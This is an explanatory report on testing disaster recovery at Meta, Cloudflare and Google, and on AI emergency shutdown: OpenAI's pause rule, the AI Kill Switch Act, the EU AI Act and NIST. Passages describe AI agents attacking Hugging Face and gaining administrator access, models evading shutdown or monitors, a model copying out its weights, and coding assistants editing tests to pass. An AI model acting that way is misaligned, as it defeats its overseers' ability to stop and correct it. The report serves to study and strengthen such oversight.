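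The sealed tests found dependencies that a reader of the code would be unlikely to suspect. A routine Python upgrade made recovery tools rely on obscure services. Authorization checks made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end, and logging libraries became able to crash the tools that start software. Caches had hidden other problems, as they did at OpenAI in December 2024, and some teams first saw how their service behaves without cached settings when they ran it in BellJar. After each successful test, the system also rewrites the recovery instructions using the commands that worked. These updates could matter as much as the test itself, since poor documents or procedures delayed the response to about a tenth of the incidents in the Microsoft Teams study.

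BellJar does not verify each team's list of services assumed to be healthy, so it can miss circular dependencies. Suppose the login team lists the database as healthy, and the database team lists the login service. Both recovery tests pass, but if both services go down together, neither can start. Meta acknowledges that individual tests cannot find such loops and has begun combining the lists into one graph to look for them.

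### Switching off whole regions

Testing one service in isolation cannot show what happens when thousands restart together. Facebook's storm drills go back to October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy passed within 30 miles of one of its three main data centres. In each drill, engineers isolate a region (a group of neighbouring data-centre buildings) and check that the other regions can handle its work.

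*The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023), from the engineering conference series @Scale, explains why Meta made the drills harsher. In the winter of 2022, a European grid operator was likely to ask Meta to cut power use in one region by between 50% and 100%. Meta had disconnected regions before but had never shut one down completely and restarted it, so it began to practise this in drills called Power Storms. In the first version, Twine, the system that starts and stops Meta's software, acted on the shutdown signal it was sending to everything else. It stopped too early and left other services running with nothing to shut them down.

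Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes a later drill that, unlike the Power Storms, gives staff no time to prepare. Engineers cut the power to an entire region at once, take no precautions beforehand, and wait about as long as a real response takes before moving work elsewhere. They first tested new regions that were not yet in use, then "shadow" regions that replicate real ones, then the newest and smallest working regions, and finally large regions that held critical storage and AI workloads.

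Restarting a region exposes circular dependencies that normal operation hides. Millions of services have to start at once, and the control plane of Twine, Meta's cluster manager, has to be running before any of them can start. Meta uses BellJar to find circular dependencies among Twine's components before release, and keeps a recovery kit for starting those components by hand if a circular dependency gets through. Meta also changed the components to ignore shutdown signals caused by power events.

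So far the instant power cuts have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta is still working towards testing regions that serve live users. Other tests have disconnected two regions at the same time, but none of the drills in these accounts cuts every region off from the others, as happened in 2021. Facebook's storm drills before that outage had not simulated this case. They had prepared staff to bring the load back but gave them no practice in reaching their routers with the backbone down. Facebook promised afterwards to look for ways to simulate such an outage.

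Cloudflare also lost most of its control plane in a failure it had not tested. In 2023 the company ran its control plane from three data centres in Oregon and intended it to survive the loss of any one of them. According to Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, engineers had switched off two of the data centres, separately and together, but in the third they had switched off only the machines belonging to the shared cluster. On 2 November the whole third building lost power. Two log-processing systems ran only there, and services that Cloudflare had thought independent of the building turned out to need them. The partial test had not exposed this dependency because it left those systems running. Most of the control plane was down for about six hours, and some services did not return until 4 November.

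Cloudflare then moved its databases and added capacity, and in February 2024 it staged the loss of the building. The test revealed a flaw in the system that delivers logs to customers, but customers noticed nothing because a copy in Amsterdam took over. On 26 March the building lost power again. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024) report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that customers regained use of the control plane within seven minutes, without any action by staff. Restarting the building's equipment took about 10 hours, compared with 72 the first time.

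Most of that improvement came from the new databases and capacity. The February test showed that they worked, while there was still time to fix the flaw. It also tested exactly the failure that followed. In November 2025, by contrast, Cloudflare's buildings kept their power, but the proxy that staff needed to log in crashed. Switching off a data centre in Oregon would not have revealed that weakness.

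### Drills that include the staff

A recovery path also needs people who can find the instructions, reach one another and get approval. Google's annual Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, tests whether they can. Engineers founded it in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It lasts several days, involves hundreds of staff and deliberately keeps some experts and managers from helping.

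*Weathering the Unexpected*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The organisers took down a data centre that held internal systems and also disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had planned to move their services onto their own desktop computers, but these were now cut off. The loss of the data centre also broke the login systems, so most teams could not log in to those computers.

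Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting the alerts required a configuration change through a system that the simulated earthquake had disabled. An approvals system moved successfully to another site but was useless, because the only people who could approve anything or appoint other approvers were in Mountain View.

Google's drills also revealed problems that a list of servers and logins would not have included. In the first test of its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. At a data centre running on generators, staff needed to buy diesel but did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

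Some Google staff can also work from "panic rooms", secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. Google describes a Friday when a configuration change made almost all its public services crash repeatedly, along with many internal tools. Several on-call engineers thought the office network had failed and went to the panic rooms, where colleagues having trouble with their normal access joined them.

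The panic rooms did not end the outage, however. Google considers it lucky that the engineer who had released the change was reading a chat channel, saw the complaints and reversed the change within five minutes, without knowing how far the damage extended. The company's backup tools and access methods worked, but it concluded that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often.

Communication can also depend on the broken system. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a February 2017 fault that logged 350 million people out of Google. Teams had expected to manage such an incident over Google Hangouts and Google Meet, which needed the same logins.

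After the two outages of late 2025, Cloudflare promised more frequent exercises of its break-glass access. Engineers then audited the tools essential for monitoring the network, finding faults and changing live systems. The audit led to the backup routes for 18 key services, with emergency scripts and proxies to support them. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill across the engineering department.

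Cloudflare has published how many people took part in the drill, but not how many got in, how long they took or which tools failed. It also does not report whether the ordinary login was off during the drill. If it was on, a backup route that depended on it would still have worked, and the drill would not have exposed the dependency. Google's accounts are more useful to other companies because they include the failures.

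### When a test causes the outage

Testing on live systems can do damage. Google once blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out which services depended on it. Within minutes, customers and staff could not reach key systems. Engineers called off the test and tried to reverse the block, but their rollback procedure was faulty. They restored access within an hour using another method they had already tested.

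In another case at Google, engineers testing routine automation asked it twice to retire the same small server site. A bug turned the second request into an order to wipe the disks at all such sites worldwide. Staff moved the traffic to larger sites and stopped the automation, so users saw little more than slower responses. But the system for reinstalling machines could not handle thousands of them at once, and rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

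DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes a loss of revenue. Google's precautions include a review by engineers from several teams, a plan for reversing each test and a command centre that can step in. A team may opt its service out if it already knows the service would fail, since the test would reveal nothing new, but not by claiming that the service would pass.

Without tests, staff try a recovery procedure for the first time in an emergency. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers shed load with a risky method they had not fully tested, and it set off further failures. Walcer and colleagues compare this to using a ladder for the first time while escaping a fire in a tall building. A controlled test also lets staff choose the hour and have the right experts ready. A real fault can happen at night when the building's only technician has been in the job for a week, as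 it did at Cloudflare's Oregon data centre in 2023.

### How long a pass stays valid

A recovery path that worked in April may be broken by June, because software teams keep adding dependencies. Suppose changes break it r times a year on average, and each test finds the break and staff fix it at once. The chance that the path is still working a time t after a test is then e^(−rt). Averaged over the time T between tests, the share of the time that the path is broken is

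1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

For a path that breaks once a year on average, this gives the following.

| Time between tests | Share of the time the path is broken |
|---|---|
| One year | 37% |
| Three months | 12% |
| One month | 4% |
| One week | 1% |

An annual drill therefore gives little assurance that a path that changes often still works, while a test that runs with every release, as at GitHub and Meta, can keep the broken share very low. But the formula holds only if tests catch every break. If they miss one in ten, the missed breaks accumulate however often the tests run. After five years, the chance that at least one has occurred is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, though a real incident may have exposed it by then.

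*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident involving a circular dependency in Twine, Meta's cluster manager. Twine runs on the servers it manages, so a separate set of schedulers manages its control plane. At some point, one of the stores that hold Twine's records had come under the ordinary scheduler instead, and that scheduler could not run without the store. Meta had tools to detect such dependencies, but they missed this one.

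Then a faulty version of the scheduler began stopping software that should have kept running, including that store. The scheduler itself then failed, so the normal means of rollback stopped working. Engineers used an emergency tool developed alongside BellJar to start the scheduler by hand, with the faulty part of the code turned off. Once it was running, they rolled back the change in the usual way.

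A staged rollout had confined the fault to one data centre, and engineers sent users elsewhere while they worked on it. Meta has since required the team to run regular drills with these tools, because engineers seldom need them and could forget how they work.

On 3 June 2026 Meta wrote that BellJar and its recovery kit had "put the specter of circular dependencies to rest". Lopreiato and colleagues published their account three weeks later but did not date the incident, so it may have happened before the improvements Meta was praising. Still, Meta had missed a loop in its most basic system despite years of drills and purpose-built detection tools. It recovered quickly because it had also prepared for loops it might miss.

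Cloudflare tries to prevent decay with written engineering rules that AI systems apply when they review new code. The published examples concern bad inputs, like those behind its 2025 outages. Cloudflare uses automation to keep its break-glass routes working, but it does not say whether any rule would flag a new dependency in one.

### No published drill for an AI service

No company appears to have published a drill in which it turned off an AI model or restored an earlier one while its normal logins or network were unavailable. Google and Meta develop AI models, and some of the regions where Meta cut power held AI workloads, but those drills tested whether data centres could recover. OpenAI promised in December 2024 to release bad changes deliberately and to practise replacing clusters, but it does not appear to have published any results.

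The closest public statement concerns discussion exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who told the news site Axios that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Talking through a scenario can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut a model down, but it will reveal a hidden dependency only if a participant already suspects it. Rogers's drills before its 2022 outage did not reveal that its operations centre had no backup links.

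AI developers may well run drills and keep them private because a list of weak points in an emergency shutdown would help an attacker. Google published its DiRT failures after fixing several of them, which suggests that some disclosure is possible.

For particularly severe safety alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. An unannounced test alarm at night would show whether the person on call can reach the pause control in that time.

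In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping its internal research jobs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports OpenAI's claim that Control Room keeps working when other systems fail. Testing this claim would mean taking down the login service or part of the network and then trying to stop a job. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. A full test of this would halt all research that depends on Control Room, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to test a few machines at a time.

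Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for organisations that use AI agents. Staff order the agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost access to every system and are doing nothing. The article recommends testing agents in groups, because OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

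This drill would test what happens after staff order a stop, but not necessarily whether they can give that order when a faulty change or the agents have disabled the login system. A company could test both by turning off single sign-on for the people in the drill and keeping out the engineers who built the switch, as Google does with its experts. To test a model rollback, the company would also have to load the previous weights, prompt and settings onto part of its fleet and time the process. This would use chips that could otherwise serve customers.

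## What AI developers and laws say about emergency shutdown

Shutdown drills are costly, so a developer might not run them unless it has promised to or the law requires it. Four things matter in these promises and laws: whether the developer must be able to stop a model or return to an earlier one, who may use that ability, whether anyone must test it, and whether it must work independently of the systems it shuts down. Most of the documents cover the first two. Few mention testing, and almost none mention independence.

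If a company's documents don't mention a practice, that is only weak evidence that the company doesn't follow it. But outsiders can't hold a company to a standard it has never published, and staff under commercial pressure may find an unwritten practice easy to drop.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 2 September 2026 OpenAI replied to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, who had asked about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, until these are ready, automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants its monitoring to respond in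 tiers, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

The rule specifies who acts and by when, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. But someone still has to carry out the pause, and if the engineer on call can't log in, the activity continues past the deadline.

A timer could remove that weakness, much as a router can undo a change that nobody confirms. The activity would stop automatically after 30 minutes unless an engineer marked the alert as false, so a failed login would lead to an unnecessary pause instead of a missed one. The timer would not help if it ran on a machine that the agents controlled.

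Stopping at once would be safer still, but false alarms would interrupt work more often. Suppose a developer gets 50 severe alerts a year, 48 of them false, and engineers take 20 minutes on average to clear each false one. If work paused at every alert, false alarms would interrupt it for 48 × 20 minutes, or 16 hours, a year. A 30-minute timer would prevent interruptions from false alarms that engineers clear in time, but it would give a real incident up to half an hour to develop. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

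OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents gained administrator access to some of its internal infrastructure, so a stop control must not rely on that access being intact. A heading in OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls for security controls that are "robust and independent of one another" across prevention, detection and mitigation. This general principle does not specify which logins or networks a stop control may share with the research systems. OpenAI later made a stronger claim about Control Room but has not published a test of it.

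### What the safety frameworks leave out

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess dangerous abilities and how they will respond to them. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. The framework counts the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as a loss of control, but its sections on safety measures and incident response do not describe a shutdown control. They refer to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff classify, investigate and contain an incident. That plan may well name a shutdown control and the people who can use it.

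AI developers' safety frameworks more often specify when to stop than how to stop. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three policies it compared included conditions for halting development and deployment. The 2025 editions of several frameworks had similar conditions. Meta's committed the company to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. Google DeepMind's added the danger that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down.

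xAI's 2025 framework was more direct. If leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would shut it down fully until it had a more targeted response. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to withdraw a model and substitute a less capable one if necessary safeguards could not be put in place. It also promised exercises to prepare staff for emergencies, including pausing training and restricting access to a model. Exercises of that kind could expose a broken recovery path if staff really operated the controls. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a promise made in 2025 may no longer hold.

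Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, has asked Anthropic for some of the missing detail. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, he complains that the company did not explain which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Engineers need something close to that list to choose a shutdown control that would still work after a compromise. His follow-up letter also lists Anthropic's internal rules for escalating incidents to its leaders as missing.

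Anthropic may have good answers and the usual security reason to withhold them. A company could still publish the date of its last shutdown test, how long the shutdown took and whether the ordinary login was off. None of this would reveal an unrepaired weak point. An outside auditor could check the rest in confidence. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal and external safety auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary.

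### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would legally require companies to be able to stop their AI models. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The requirement would apply only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

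Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), starting within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

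Company staff would operate the switch, but the Secretary could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The Secretary's power to give orders does not cover imminent events, although *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office, describes the bill as dealing with them too. The rules could still require companies to prepare milder measures for a credible risk.

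A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". CISA must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and allows the company to restore the model later.

The bill does not require testing the switch before an emergency or limit what the switch may depend on. The invented AI company whose login service relied on its safety classifier could comply if its console had a button that stopped the model on ordinary days. CISA could address testing and what the switch depends on in its rules, or in the voluntary standards it must publish within 180 days, but the bill does not require it to.

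The bill does not specify how CISA would deliver the order to a developer whose email and phones had failed, or how the developer would confirm that the order was genuine. Rogers faced a similar problem in 2022, when it could not promptly warn the 911 networks. CISA and developers could exchange phone numbers on different carriers in advance at very little cost.

A company could pay up to $2 million for each day it violated the law, or up to $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Because the deadline starts at discovery, a company that never tests its shutdown switch has no deadline until an order exposes the fault, while one that tests every month may keep finding defects that it must repair on time. A company with a broken switch might also escape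 a fine for failing to obey an order if it repaired the switch within the 30 days. A required annual drill would remove much of the advantage of not testing.

In writing its rules under the bill, CISA must consider a graduated set of measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving an operation to a backup system or rolling it back to an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Having to consider these things does not oblige CISA to require a stored earlier version or a tested way to load one.

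### A bill that might miss the July incident

Many supporters cite OpenAI's July incident as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the definition of a covered incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

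The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because a company that tests whether its model will resist shutdown should not trigger a federal order whenever the model does. Applied literally, though, it could also excuse a test that escapes its limits. One could argue that an attack on another company is no longer structured testing, even if it began that way, but the bill's wording does not settle this. The drafters were probably not thinking about such a case, since the sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

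A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reach further. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's overview, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover models still in the laboratory and would not require harm to have already happened.

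Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to official House records. Broadband Breakfast found it still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects in the next House are better because Democrats will control the chamber and Lieu will be one of their leaders. In early December, AP reported that some lawmakers wanted certain companies to preserve a kill switch, but that Congress had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

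### European rules

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate provisions on stopping AI, which apply to different products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. At Browns Ferry, stopping the chain reaction did not by itself make the reactor safe. Similarly, an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old database and some in the new.

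The Act requires makers to test high-risk systems before selling them, and a thorough test would include the stop button. If the system keeps changing, that single test is weak evidence that the button will still work years later. Under the simple model used earlier, a path that breaks once a year on average has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of having broken within a year of its last test. On independence, Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but leaves the choice to the maker.

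Article 93 lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Constantin reports that the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The article does not require developers to build or test a shutdown control in advance. To stop a model only in the EU, a developer would also need to separate users there from everyone else. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned Fable 5 off for everyone. Location is easier to estimate than nationality, but a developer that had never tried a regional shutdown might also have to turn its model off everywhere.

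The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they find its risks unacceptable. Signatories therefore need a working way to withdraw a model, but the code doesn't prescribe drills or an out-of-band path, meaning one separate from their normal systems. The chapter defines loss of control in much the same terms as OpenAI's framework. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

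### California and NIST

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, but the law does not require a shutdown control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one of the resulting documents.

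SB 53 makes it easier to catch a company that breaks its own published promises, so a developer that publishes a vague promise is harder to fault than one that promises monthly shutdown drills and misses one. Casar's questions to Anthropic carry no penalty, but they address the practical details more directly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Its item Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and make sure the people responsible understand it. NIST's companion playbook suggests reviewing the procedures regularly, including plans for backup systems. Such a review, like a tabletop exercise, will miss most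 hidden dependencies.

| Document | Must a way to stop exist? | Who uses it or can demand its use? | Must anyone test it? | Must it be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Staff can pause activity, and automatic shutdown is in development | Staff who respond to alerts | Nothing published | A general principle only |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes, for large commercial services | Company staff, on government orders if necessary | No | No |
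| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The people assigned to oversee the system | General testing before sale | Backup plans are optional |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Only by implication | The European Commission can demand it | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Only by implication | The developer | No specific drill | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Not specified | No | No |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | Staff whom the organisation assigns | Regular review suggested | Backup plans suggested |

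### Copies that no switch can reach

Critics of mandatory kill switches object that a developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and the developer cannot shut down those copies.

The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address the shutdown of open-weight models. It would require CISA to consider how developers make weights available when defining which systems the law covers. It would also apply to companies that operate a covered system but did not develop it, so a cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting somebody else's open model could need a shutdown switch. The bill would not reach smaller hosts, foreign services outside US jurisdiction or criminals.

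Shutdown orders could also make this gap larger. In a letter, senators warned that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach to AI models increased the incentive to use open-weight models from China (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). The letter is dated 4 August, and the senators had the June order against Anthropic in mind (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). They also argued that the government cannot be passive as dangerous capabilities emerge. A predictable procedure would give customers less reason to leave, though some might leave anyway.

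For models whose weights stay private, a switch works only if staff use it before someone copies the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief, or the model itself, can send data out at 1 gigabit a second. Copying them would take about four and a half hours, so a pause within 30 minutes would interrupt it. At 10 gigabits a second, copying would take about 27 minutes, and the pause could come too late. A developer can therefore give its staff more time by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Like the switch, that limit would have to keep working if the developer lost its administrator accounts.

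### Customers who lose their model

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises another objection, that a government order could suddenly cut off businesses that rely on a model. It suggests that these businesses keep a second system ready. The suspension of Fable 5 supports this suggestion, since most customers had an alternative.

A competitor's model is a safer substitute than another model from the same developer, because a single order could remove both of that developer's models. But the competitor's model may respond differently to the same prompts, so a customer has to test it beforehand and keep testing as either it or the original model changes.

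There may also be too few chips for all of a developer's customers to switch to its rivals at once. If one developer carries 40% of all AI traffic and its rivals carry the other 60%, with room to handle 10% more than they do now, the rivals could absorb only 6% of all traffic, about a seventh of what the first developer's customers need. Hospitals and power companies would compete for that capacity with people who have less urgent needs, unless the providers had agreed beforehand whom to serve first.

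Rules that favour milder measures would reduce the harm. A developer could disable the ability that caused the incident, slow the model down or return to an earlier version, and most customers could continue working. But milder measures depend on more parts of the system working than a complete stop does. If the fault has damaged something that a model rollback needs, such as the stored weights, a complete stop may be the only option.

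### A switch in the wrong hands

Governments could also misuse a power to shut models down. Lieu responds in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that the government needs "clear authority and process". The June order against Anthropic somewhat supports his argument, because the government used existing powers to remove a model from the market.

His bill would also require the Secretary's order to be proportionate and to follow a covered incident, and it would require the Secretary to report to Congress. The company can petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But a petition does not suspend the order, and it counts as denied if the Secretary does not respond within five days. A model could therefore be off for a week before the company gets even an administrative answer. The smallest company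 the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so a week's shutdown would cost it about $10 million in sales. Defying the order for that week could bring up to $140 million in fines, so most companies would obey even an order they thought unlawful.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario gives the Secretary considerable discretion. It covers a system that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that edits a test to make its faulty program pass might qualify, and this kind of cheating is common. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over such a trivial case, but the company would have to comply with an order before contesting it. Requiring serious harm, or a credible risk of it, would narrow the power while still covering the cases that worry the bill's supporters.

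An outside attacker or an angry employee might also use the switch to cause an outage. If the switch can only stop a model, misusing it does not expose the weights or customers' data, so the harm is mostly lost service. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against one person acting alone, but it makes a genuine shutdown harder. If each of two approvers has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, both will answer in time only 81% of the time. If any two of five approvers are enough, the chance rises to 99.95%. These figures assume that the approvers' phones fail independently, which was not true at Rogers.
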